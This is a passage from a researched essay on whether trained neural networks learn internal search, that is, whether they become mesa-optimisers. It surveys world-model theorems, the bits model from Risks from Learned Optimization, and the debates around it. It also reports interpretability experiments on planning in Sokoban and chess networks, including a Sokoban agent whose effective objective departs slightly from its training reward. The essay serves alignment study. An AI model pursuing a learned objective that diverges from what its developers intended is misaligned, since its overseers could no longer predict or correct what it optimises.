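A more famous paper, Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), appears to prove much more. It argues that good regulation requires making a model, and that a brain must therefore learn by forming models of its surroundings. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* says the paper has been cited over 1,700 times, but also mentions a debate about whether the paper shows what its title claims.

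In their set-up, the state of a system and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes responds in a way that leads to outcome A and sometimes in a way that leads to B. If A is at least as common overall, always choosing A would make the outcomes more predictable. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome in each state.
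2. If several responses to a state lead to that same outcome, the regulator can drop all but one without loss. Its response is then a fixed function of the state.

Conant and Ashby call this function a model, and they admit that an optimal regulator that varies its responses needlessly is not a model. The larger problem is that the function can be trivial. Suppose a regulator can keep a room dry by leaving a shutter closed in all weather. Its response is a constant function of the weather, so by this definition a shutter that never moves is a model of the weather. The proof also assumes that the regulator has access to the system's exact state, so it never has to work that state out.

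In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth tried to repair the theorem, first by letting the regulator see only indirect evidence and judging it by expected utility instead of entropy. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it calculated the probability of each state from the evidence and acted only on those probabilities. He was not sure whether this also held for entropy, but *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for an entropy-minimising regulator with imperfect knowledge. However, a regulator can behave this way without calculating the probabilities.

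Wentworth therefore added conditions that force the regulator to store information. Information arrives in two rounds, and the regulator must carry as little as possible from the first round to the second while still deciding optimally. The second round also determines which of many decision problems the regulator faces. These problems must be varied enough that whenever two possible first-round observations imply different probabilities, at least one problem has different best answers.

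Suppose someone reads weather reports in the morning and has to accept or refuse a bet on rain in the evening. If the bet is always at even odds, they only need to remember whether rain is more likely than not. If any odds are possible, they have to remember the probability itself, since at some odds they should accept the bet if the chance of rain is 70% but refuse it if the chance is 60%, or the reverse if the bet is against rain. They can forget the reports themselves, so two different sets of reports that both imply a 60% chance can leave the same memory. Wentworth proved that, under his conditions, what the regulator stores must correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's possible states.

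This is a real model, and the variety of later problems makes it necessary. The proof assumes perfect decisions and the smallest possible memory, while trained neural networks make mistakes and often have more memory than they need. It therefore doesn't support one reader's conclusion that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will provably build and use internal models.

### Coping with changed environments

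In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) dropped the condition on memory and asked what one can infer from good decisions alone. They proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions after someone changes its environment must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of which variables influence which others and how strongly. Such a model predicts the effects of interventions, which correlations alone generally don't.

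Their assumptions define a fairly narrow setting:

- The agent makes one decision, and the decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff. Diagnosis fits this description, but steering a car does not.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so that one fixed answer is not always right.
- The agent knows which change has occurred, and does well after every change in a large set. The set includes forcing any variable to any value, shifting it, and random mixtures of such changes.

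Telling the agent about the change makes its job easier. This strengthens the result, because if the agent needs some knowledge even with this help, it would also need that knowledge without it.

The proof uses the mixtures to find the points at which the agent's best decision switches. Suppose that admitting an ill patient to hospital is worth 1, admitting a healthy one costs 1, and sending anyone home is worth 0. A doctor can't tell the patients apart but knows that a random fraction p of them were exposed to a toxin, while everyone else was made healthy. If exposure causes illness with probability q, the average value of admitting a patient is

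p·(2q − 1) − (1 − p)

If an optimal doctor starts admitting everyone when p passes 5/8, this value must be zero at 5/8, so q = 0.8. We can therefore infer the toxin's effect from when the doctor switches, without asking the doctor about it. With many such mixtures, Richens and Everitt recover the whole causal network behind the payoff, including variables that the agent cannot observe.

The theorem holds for almost all tasks that meet the assumptions. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as tasks where a variable affects how much the payoff varies but not its average. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is approximate. Its error is roughly proportional to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent can work out good decisions from an approximate causal model.

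Most useful work falls outside the first assumption, because workers change the things they work on. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify their proofs, and they expected that they could remove it. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, whose title indicates that the result holds without the assumption. The requirement that an agent succeed across such a large set of changes is harder to remove, because an agent that copes with only a few kinds of change may need only part of the causal model.

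### Reaching many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals, which is closer to Shah's idea of generality. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its rules never change. The agent sees the current state in full and has at least two actions. A world model here is an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

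A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot could either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe its choices can then recover each P with an error of at most

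√( 2·P·(1 − P) / ((n − 1)·(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent, so δ = 0.5. For an event with P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 101 and at most 0.01 when n = 10,001. So even a mediocre agent needs accurate knowledge to manage very long sequences. But for a rare event with P = 0.001, the limit on the error at n = 101 is about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so the agent could be badly wrong about rare events, including dangerous ones.

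The proof relies on goals that make the agent choose between two incompatible outcomes. Suppose an agent will pull a lever 100 times and must choose whether the lever will work at most k times or more than k times. Its first action shows its choice, and it succeeds if that outcome happens. If the lever works 70% of the time, a competent agent chooses "more than k" when k is 50 and "at most k" when k is 90, and it switches when k is about 70. The switching point can be used to estimate the probability, and the estimate is more accurate with more pulls.

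However, Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent pursues only immediate results, even perfect choices reveal no useful limits on the individual probabilities. The agent may know which of two levers is more likely to work without knowing how often either does. Similarly, a thermostat works as long as heating makes the room warmer, whether or not it can predict by how much.

They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but a building site has far more states, and an agent there can't see everything relevant to its task.

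Richens and colleagues concluded that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. They contrasted this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from sensing and acting alone. The two positions are partly compatible, because a robot can do one job well by reacting to what it senses, as the switch and the running sum do. The theorem concerns agents that can pursue a huge range of multi-step goals without practice. The original proof didn't cover agents that can't see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that case, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents related theorems about decisions under uncertainty.

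### From a model to a search

An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changed environments than to reach many goals in one environment. For example, a warning light and a valve in a factory might always change at the same moment. An agent that uses the ordinary controls can plan for any goal knowing only that the light and valve change together. If someone tapes over the light, the agent also needs to know whether the light controls the valve. Richens and colleagues showed that success at many goals doesn't require this knowledge.

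For Shah's argument, this means that a robust optimiser for one job may need to model only the disturbances it has to cancel, and one stored number can be enough. A general AI needs a much broader model because it has to cope with many goals in many environments. The theorems therefore support the idea that a general AI will contain a lot of knowledge about how the world works.

These results don't show that a robust controller will search. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The imaginary table of ready-made responses would satisfy their definition of a competent agent, and their method would extract an accurate world model from it, yet the table never generates or compares options when it runs. An agent "contains" a world model here only in the sense that someone who studies its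 choices could work the model out.

A system can use a model without searching. The controller that best weights a poor sensor's readings keeps an estimate of x, predicts how x will move, and corrects the prediction after each reading. It then calculates its push by multiplying the estimate by a fixed number. The designer worked out that number in advance, and any comparison of alternatives took place then.

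For general agents, the number of possible goals is a better argument for search than any of these theorems. Even the test environment with 20 states and five actions has 100 combinations of state and action, and any set of them can serve as a target. That gives about 10³⁰ possible targets for a single sub-goal, far too many to store in a table. A compact agent therefore has to compute its responses, and it could do so by searching through plans with a world model or by combining learned heuristics that work for most goals. Experimenters have to look inside trained networks to find out which method they use.

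## When training should favour a learned optimiser

Whether a trained network searches through options or combines learned heuristics depends partly on how much training each method needs. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave a simple formula for when training should favour search. They called it a toy model and didn't test it on networks, because they expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. The formula is still useful because it shows which features of a task would have to matter.

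### A budget of bits

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining possibilities. If one policy in 1,024 is good enough for a job, finding one takes ten bits. Training can supply those bits in advance by tuning the policy, or the trained system can supply them as it runs by comparing actions. Picking the best of 32 candidate actions supplies five bits. Tic-tac-toe needs no search at run time, because a few simple rules give perfect play.

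Suppose training can supply P bits in total, a number roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The environment comes in N kinds of situation, and each kind needs a completely different policy. Producing a system that can supply x bits of search when it runs uses up f(x) of the budget, and the remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning. Tuning for one kind of situation does nothing for the others, so each kind gets only one Nth of those bits. The system can aim all of its search at the situation it is actually in, so search needs no such division. Each kind of situation therefore gets this many bits:

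(P − f(x))/N + x

The model assumes that training arrives at the x that makes this total largest, with f(x) no greater than P.

Hubinger and colleagues do not specify f. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², so that each extra bit of search uses more of the budget than the one before. Increasing x then adds to the total at a rate of 1 and takes away from tuning at a rate of 2x/N. The two rates are equal at x = N/2, unless the budget runs out first, at x = √1,000, or about 31.6.

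| Kinds of situation (N) | Bits from tuning alone | Best x | Bits left from tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 |

With ten kinds of situation, search is barely worthwhile. With 100, the whole budget goes into search, and the system does about three times as well as it would with tuning alone. Adding more kinds of situation does no further harm, because no tuning budget is left to divide among them.

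More training can reverse the pattern. If P rises to 100,000 while N stays at 100, the best x is 50, but tuning now supplies 975 of the 1,025 bits. A critic of the paper similarly suspected that if a network was doing something like a tree search, a larger network trained in the same way might stop doing it. In the model, search remains, but it supplies only 5% of the bits. However, developers usually broaden the training tasks as budgets grow. If N also rises a hundredfold, search supplies all the bits again. With this f, that happens whenever N exceeds twice the square root of P.

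### Noise and variety

Shah based his argument on the world being both complex and noisy, and his example of the car without sensors relied mainly on the noise. In the bits model, noise alone gives almost no reason to search.

Suppose a random disturbance pushes a quantity up or down by 0.1 at every step. Over 100 steps there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of disturbances. If the corrections had to be written in advance, each sequence would need its own list, but a single feedback rule handles them all. N counts the situations that need different policies, so here it is 1. With P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², search would then supply half a bit out of about 1,000.

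Noise raises N only when the disturbances call for different policies. The controller with one running sum cancels a constant disturbance but makes an alternating one worse, so a system that might face either must handle two kinds of situation. On a building site, a crane with a good stabiliser can handle gusts of wind with one policy, so the gusts don't raise N. A late delivery, a flooded trench and a missing permit do raise it, because a rule that deals with one doesn't help with the others.

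Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague. For example, it isn't clear whether N is larger for an environment whose broad features stay the same while its details are random, or for one with two broad categories. They suggest changing the variety at one level while holding the rest constant.

N also depends on how sophisticated a rule one allows. In Bania's example, a push might move the system either way. The two possibilities call for opposite actions, but the rule of trying a push and then correcting works for both. An agent following this rule learns which way the push moves the system without comparing plans. Variety therefore favours search only to the extent that no simple rule covers all the situations.

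So the two halves of Shah's phrase support different conclusions. Noise is a reason to expect feedback, and hence a robust optimiser in Flint's sense. We should expect internal search as well only if new kinds of problem keep arising.

### Does search cost the same everywhere?

The model also assumes that f doesn't depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues originally justified this by saying that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. A commenter, probably Shah, replied that this was false for any optimiser except an idealised one with unlimited computing power. The commenter pointed out that practical optimisers are efficient because they contain knowledge about their problems.

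Some computing problems are hard in general but easy when they have a particular structure. For example, deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together is easy if each condition involves at most two variables, and finding the longest path through a network is easy if all the links are one-way and never form a loop. A trained program can take advantage of such structure only if training has given it a method for doing so.

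One of the paper's authors replied that f would vary, but that environments probably differ more in how much optimisation they need than in how hard it is to build an optimiser for them. The commenter said he had the opposite intuition, and the exchange ended there. The published footnote now says only that the cost should be "relatively independent" of the environment.

Suppose the budget needed for search grows in proportion to N, so that f(x) = N·x²/10, which matches the earlier case at N = 10. The best x is now 5 at N = 10, 50 and 100, and search supplies 5 of 102.5, 22.5 and 12.5 bits respectively. Its share still rises, because each task gets so much less tuning, but the system never becomes a powerful searcher. Beyond N = 400, the budget is too small for even five bits of search. The objection therefore greatly weakens the argument without reversing it, unless much of the knowledge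 an optimiser needs is useful on every task.

### Other pressures during training

Hubinger and colleagues also expect training to produce search because search is compact. Suppose the task is to output a path through one long maze. Writing down a route with 100,000 two-way junctions takes 100,000 bits, one for each junction. A maze-solving program of 500 characters takes 4,000 bits and works for every maze. If training favours short programs, it might produce the general solver even though it used only one maze.

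Training may favour generality, but a general solver doesn't have to search. For example, a program that always follows the wall on one side will get through any maze whose walls all connect, without comparing routes.

How strongly training favours compact solutions depends on how it is set up. Engineers sometimes penalise large weights or make parts of a network share weights, but networks tend to fit simple functions even without these measures. Evolution is more tightly constrained because DNA must specify a brain indirectly, in far less space than a list of its connections would take. Hubinger and colleagues call this constraint an information funnel and note that ordinary deep learning lacks one because it sets every weight directly.

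A penalty on running time makes training less likely to favour a learned optimiser, because it rewards heuristics prepared in advance. One conjecture is that the smallest possible circuit for a task is never a learned optimiser. Memory partly offsets time limits, since a system that can store intermediate results can continue a computation over several steps.

Gradient descent must also be able to reach a learned optimiser. It improves a network by small changes, so it needs a path along which performance rises nearly all the way, and a partly built planner may be useless. One can add this to the example by making the first 500 bits spent on search produce no benefit, so that f(x) = 500 + x² for any x above zero. The best system then uses no search up to N = 44, but from N = 45 it relies entirely on search and supplies about 22 bits. Gradient descent may never reach the search-based system,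 because every intermediate system performs worse than the one it started from.

Training may also favour a learned optimiser when a network has to predict people. To predict someone who plans, the network may need machinery for planning, which it could then use for other purposes. This could apply to any system trained on human writing, even if its task doesn't mention people. In a discussion of the paper, one of its authors called this argument fairly speculative.

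Engineers can also write the search themselves, as they have for chess programs, and train only the part that evaluates positions. Learning its own search would then improve the network's performance less.

Another option is to build many narrow systems instead of a general one. In the original example, one system that handles 100 kinds of situation gets 31.6 bits in each, all from search. Ten systems that handle ten kinds each would get 102.5 bits per kind, with only five from search, but they would take ten times as much training in total. If they split the original 1,000 bits between them, they would get only 12.5 bits per kind. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that narrow services might stay competitive with a general system, but in their model this requires either much more training or knowledge that the services can share.

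### The case for general-purpose search

The formula doesn't specify what kind of search a network would learn. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (2022) argued that the network would learn a process that takes a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan. His example was a man he called Benito, whose job had included building a prototype office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Benito did most of these tasks decently despite doing them only once, so he can't have learned a separate routine for each.

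Wentworth thought many people doubted that networks would search because they pictured the wrong algorithm, one that generates whole plans and throws out the bad ones. People rarely plan that way. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries first looks for a free hour, then chooses a shop near where they'll be. If a plan involves ten choices with ten options each, there are ten billion whole plans, but someone who can settle each choice separately considers only 100 options.

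Training may favour a search that accepts any goal, because the same search can then solve each part of a divided problem. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, a path-finding program looks for routes to places in between, such as Sacramento. Each of those is another path-finding problem, so one procedure can solve them all if it accepts any start and end point. Even a system trained for a single goal may therefore benefit from a part that people could, in principle, direct at other goals.

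Efficient search needs heuristics, and Wentworth argued that a system can generate these in a general way. One method is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve what is left and use the answer as a guide. If a program ignores the walls of a maze, the solution is a straight line to the exit. It can then first try the corridors that bring it closest to the exit, although in some mazes this will lead it the wrong way.

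He also observed that heuristics tend to depend on the environment more than on the goal. For example, a busy person should look for a free hour first whether they are planning a holiday, a meeting or a workout. This partly answers the objection about f. If N counts different goals in one environment, training can build in the relevant knowledge once and use it for all of them, so the computation needed for search need not rise much. The objection still applies if N counts environments with different structures.

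Thane Ruthenis commented that agents often meet situations whose answers they could not have memorised, and that this creates direct pressure towards generality if failure is fatal. Wentworth agreed that he had missed an important point. Another reader, Leon Lang, asked how such a planner solves the small problems it is left with, since even a website that lists open shops has to check a database. Wentworth replied that trying options one by one is fine once a problem is small, because most of the work is in making it small.

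### What gradient descent selects for

Ivan Vendrov had argued shortly before, in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), that the compactness argument carries over human programmers' preference for short programs. Programmers have this preference because their own time is worth more than the computer's, and the shortest program for a task is often a search. His extreme example was a sorting program that shuffles a list until it is in order. It needs very little code, but sorting ten items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

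A neural network has a fixed amount of computation and memory each time it runs. For illustration, Vendrov imagined a limit of 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Anything the network uses for search is unavailable for better heuristics.

These limits greatly reduce how much search can contribute in the bits model. Supplying 31.6 bits by brute force would require comparing about 3.3 billion candidates. Vendrov's imagined network can do only five billion multiplications and additions, so if judging one candidate takes a million, it can compare at most 5,000, which supplies 12.3 bits. With N = 100, the best total is then 20.8 bits, compared with 31.6 in the uncapped model and 10 from tuning alone. Even this figure favours search, because it assumes that judging candidates takes nothing away from the heuristics. However,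 Wentworth's shortcuts could extract more bits from the same amount of computing.

Vendrov also doubted that gradient descent favours short descriptions at all. He thought it selects for weights with a small norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. A million weights all equal to 1,000 have a very short description but a norm of a million. A million random weights of about 0.001 have a norm of about 1 but no short description. Wentworth had argued that a compact policy leaves more weights free to vary, so more settings of the network produce it and training is more likely to find it. The dispute was left unsettled, though another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, said he had some mathematical hints that a small norm and a short description may be closely related.

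Vendrov's argument doesn't rule out controllers that steer towards a target without comparing options. He also thought training might produce search where a task has few regularities to exploit, such as solving mazes that change every time.

A commenter on the work of Hubinger and colleagues described a game in which search works and heuristics don't. On each of ten turns, the player adds A or B to a string of text and then replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to predict without computing it. The player wins if the first bit of the final hash is 1. From a random starting string, about half of all sequences should win, so a program that tries them one by one needs about two attempts. Heuristics don't help because similar strings have completely different hashes. The commenter was replying to a critic who believed that heuristics alone could reach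 any level of performance. The critic conceded this case but said he had meant "realistic" tasks, which he didn't know how to define.

After reading Wentworth's essay, Vendrov wrote that general methods for generating heuristics were a strong argument for search, and that he now thought search considerably more likely. He thought the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same part repeatedly. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can't do this within a single pass.

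Vendrov and Wentworth disagreed partly over the meaning of "search". Vendrov meant evaluating many candidates before returning the best, so he would not say that a person who considers a few dozen possibilities is doing much search. Wentworth meant solving a broad class of problems by whatever method works. A network that uses abstractions and subproblems to find a plan after weighing very few options could therefore be searching in Wentworth's sense but hardly searching in Vendrov's. It would also be a borderline learned optimiser under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

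*Searching for Search* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, suggests that a network might search over threats in a chess position instead of moves, or over simplified versions of a problem. An experimenter who looks only for lists of candidate moves could therefore miss the search. Strong chess players remember real positions well because they see familiar groups of pieces, and this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A network's options might likewise be compressed into a form people would struggle to recognise.

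The essay also explains why a transformer may have trouble repeating a procedure. Information moves through its layers once, in order, and each layer has its own weights. If a search needs to judge positions at several stages, the transformer has to learn how to judge them separately for each stage. This can cancel the search's advantage in compactness. For example, if the 4,000-bit maze program needs a separate copy for each of 50 repetitions, it takes 200,000 bits, twice as many as the memorised route.

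These objections are weaker in 2026 than they were in 2022. Since late 2024, developers have trained language models to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The model reads its earlier text each time it writes more, and every pass uses the same weights, so it can take many more steps and reuse the same procedures. The limits still apply within a single pass, but a system can now propose an option in writing, judge it and try another, even if no single pass contains a search.

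### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge, also at Conjecture, took a middle position in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimiser works out an answer when it is given a problem, like a game program that examines possible moves and picks the best. An amortised optimiser learns from many solved examples how to map a problem straight to a solution.

The name refers to spreading the initial computing over many uses. Suppose that solving a problem directly takes 1,000 units of computing and a learned function takes one. Collecting 10,000 solved examples to train the function would take ten million units. If we ignore the computing used for the training itself, the function saves enough to make up for this after about 10,000 uses, provided the new problems resemble the old ones.

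In the bits model, tuning is amortised optimisation and x is direct optimisation, and the best system at N = 50 combines them. Millidge expected general AI to be a hybrid that relies mostly on amortised optimisation. He thought people are like this too. They act mostly from habit in familiar situations or when they have a lot on their minds, but they can plan when a problem is new and important enough.

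Developers can already choose how much to rely on selecting among a model's answers and how much on training. One reader compared two ways of improving a language model's answers with a reward model, a second network trained to score them. The developer can generate 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score, which supplies four bits of selection per question. Or they can train the language model on the scores until its first answer is usually good, which takes more computing in advance and much less afterwards.

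Millidge thought the difference mattered for safety. A direct optimiser with enough computing power can behave quite unlike it did before. An amortised one depends on how well its learned function generalises, so it should mostly stay close to its training data. A reader objected that staying close to the data is not necessarily safe, since any behaviour can be described as imitating some set of data. The data may also come from people who plan, and a network that imitates them well might do some planning too.

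In these terms, a learned optimiser is a direct optimiser that forms inside a function that training was supposed to amortise. Millidge thought a powerful one was unlikely to form within a single pass, for much the same reasons as *Searching for Search*, but that one could form across several passes if the network passed information forward in the text it writes. Another reader replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs, and that a network can compute a surprisingly wide range of functions in one pass.

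Noise is also a reason to prefer a fixed feedback rule to planning when one rule can handle all the disturbances. In the discussion of *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a reply that appears to be Millidge's explains that small errors in a long plan quickly grow, so engineers who use planning in practice make a new plan at every step. A planner that considers three possible pushes at each of the next five steps compares 243 sequences each time it plans, or 24,300 if it plans 100 times, while a fixed feedback rule needs 100 multiplications. Planning is worth the extra computation only when the problems vary too much for one rule to handle. The same reply adds that there is still no good model of how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between direct and amortised optimisation.

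## Experiments on whether trained networks learn to optimise

If the bits model is right, a network trained on a wide enough range of tasks will learn a general procedure instead of separate answers. Researchers can test this by controlling how many tasks a network trains on and then giving it new ones. To find out whether the procedure involves planning, they have to look inside the network and check whether changing what they find there changes its behaviour.

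### Varying the number of tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran such a test with linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. The transformer saw up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and an output. The output was the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the matching hidden number, plus some noise. The transformer then had to predict the output for new inputs. Its weights stayed fixed while it read the examples, so it had to work out the hidden numbers as it ran.

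A network can do this well in two ways. One is to memorise the training tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. No method does better on the training tasks. The other way is to use ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates the hidden numbers from the examples alone and works on tasks the network has never seen.

Suppose a task is a single number and a network has trained only on the tasks 1 and 4. Given 16 examples of a new task, 2, the memoriser gives 1 because it is the nearer of the two training tasks. Ridge regression gives about 1.97, slightly below 2 because it allows for noise.

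With up to 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression. With about 33,000 tasks, it did as well as ridge regression even on new tasks far from its training tasks.

Raventós and colleagues then trained the transformer for longer on the same tasks. With up to about 16,000 tasks, longer training generally made it more like the memoriser. From about 33,000 tasks, longer training made it more like ridge regression, although memorising would have scored better on the training tasks.

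This partly supports the bits model, in which variety favours working out an answer at run time. In that model, however, more training on a fixed number of tasks always shifts work back to tuning, and the experiment found this only below the threshold. Above it, gradient descent kept moving towards the general procedure and away from the solution with the lowest training error. A formula that assumes training finds the best-scoring system can therefore underestimate how general the result will be.

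The threshold also depended on the network. A smaller transformer switched somewhere between 2,000 and 4,000 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. This fits the suspicion that larger networks need general methods less. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Doubling the number of inputs roughly doubled the threshold, even though the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. The transformer therefore didn't need training tasks close to every task it might later be given.

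Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients, but its formula gives the answer without comparing candidates, just as algebra gives x = 3 as the minimum of (x − 3)². Raventós and colleagues studied the transformer's predictions but not how it computed them, so it may have used the formula, a series of improving guesses or something else. In any case, it predicted numbers and had no environment to act on.

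*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) applied the same idea to an agent. The agent, AdA, was a large transformer trained by meta-reinforcement learning, which rewards a model across many tasks so that it learns to adapt within each one. The simulated world had over 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, and an automated curriculum chose which ones to train on. On new tasks, AdA adapted about as quickly as trained human players. How well it adapted depended on the number and complexity of its training tasks, the curriculum, and the design of its memory.

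AdA finds out what kind of world it is in and acts on what it learns, which is the ability Kosoy wanted a definition of agency to include. But an agent can adapt without comparing plans, as in Bania's example of the push with an unknown direction, so we can't tell from AdA's success on new tasks whether it plans.

### A plan for pushing boxes

Researchers have studied learned planning most thoroughly in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning they gave it neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure. The network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries information from one move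 to the next.

Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network for a billion steps, after which it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A network designed to simulate future moves solved 84%. When they made the recurrent network stand still for a few moves at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A network that only mapped positions to moves would have gained nothing from the delay.

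They also varied the number of training levels. With 10,000, the network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer, run once per move. In the regression experiment, extra capacity had made memorising more likely, but here the larger network generalised better. One possible reason is that it also had more steps of computation before each move, which would help it carry out a general procedure but not recall a memorised response.

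Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone, but Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the network's internal activity. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from that activity. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and another to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all.

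The results, drawn as arrows on the board, formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network first formed an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the routes became more accurate as the network kept running.

To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one box. The agent normally chose the short route. They altered the network's activity so that the probe would indicate the long route instead, and counted how often the agent solved the level by that route. As a control, they made changes of similar size using probes with random settings.

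| Layer altered | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control results varied greatly between random probes, but the difference is clear in the third layer. The network represents a route, and changing that representation changes where the agent goes.

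Hand-made levels are easy, however. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on hard levels that it couldn't solve by taking the nearest opportunity. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Altering the network's activity made a box go in a chosen direction 49% of the time, and in 83% of cases at least one of the three alternative directions worked. The alterations tended to fail when they would have left a box stuck.

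The agent also often walked in circles before making an irreversible push. Its plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so the delay probably has the same effect as the forced waiting. The agent learned this behaviour in training, where the reward for solving more levels outweighed the small penalty for each step.

A network can have a plan without searching, because search requires comparing several plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network stored a value for each plan, and the levels where extra waiting helped most were not those where a standard search algorithm examined the most positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network improved a single plan without searching.

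A later study changed this picture. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. The network stores its plan in what they call path channels, each of which is a map of the board for one direction of movement. High activity on a square means that a box or the agent should leave it in that direction. The plan develops in four ways:

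- Boxes and targets start short pieces of route on nearby squares.
- The connections between channels extend each piece by a square at a time, and turn it if it can't continue straight.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it.
- When two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The researchers tested this account by erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier moves. The network then solved 57.6% fewer levels, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other channels. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first and one soon disappeared. When the researchers cut the connections that let one route suppress the other, both remained.

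Taufeeque and colleagues reasonably describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, because it generates alternative routes, discards those that fail and keeps the strongest, with activity at the targets serving as the objective. Training penalised every step, but the path channels don't record how long a route is. Selection depends partly on which route connects to a target first. This usually favours shorter routes, but the researchers exploited it to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The network's effective objective therefore differs slightly from its reward, though in this case the difference is harmless.

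### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search program and studied the network that proposes moves. This network is a transformer with 109 million weights that processes each board position in a single pass and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

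In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A player who doesn't foresee the rook move would only see a lost knight. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should already affect its choice of first move.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move, ran the network on the changed board, and copied its activity for one square into a run on the original board. In the tenth layer, copying the activity for the square of the third move reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. Copying the activity for the most influential unrelated square would have reduced a 50% probability only to about 37%.

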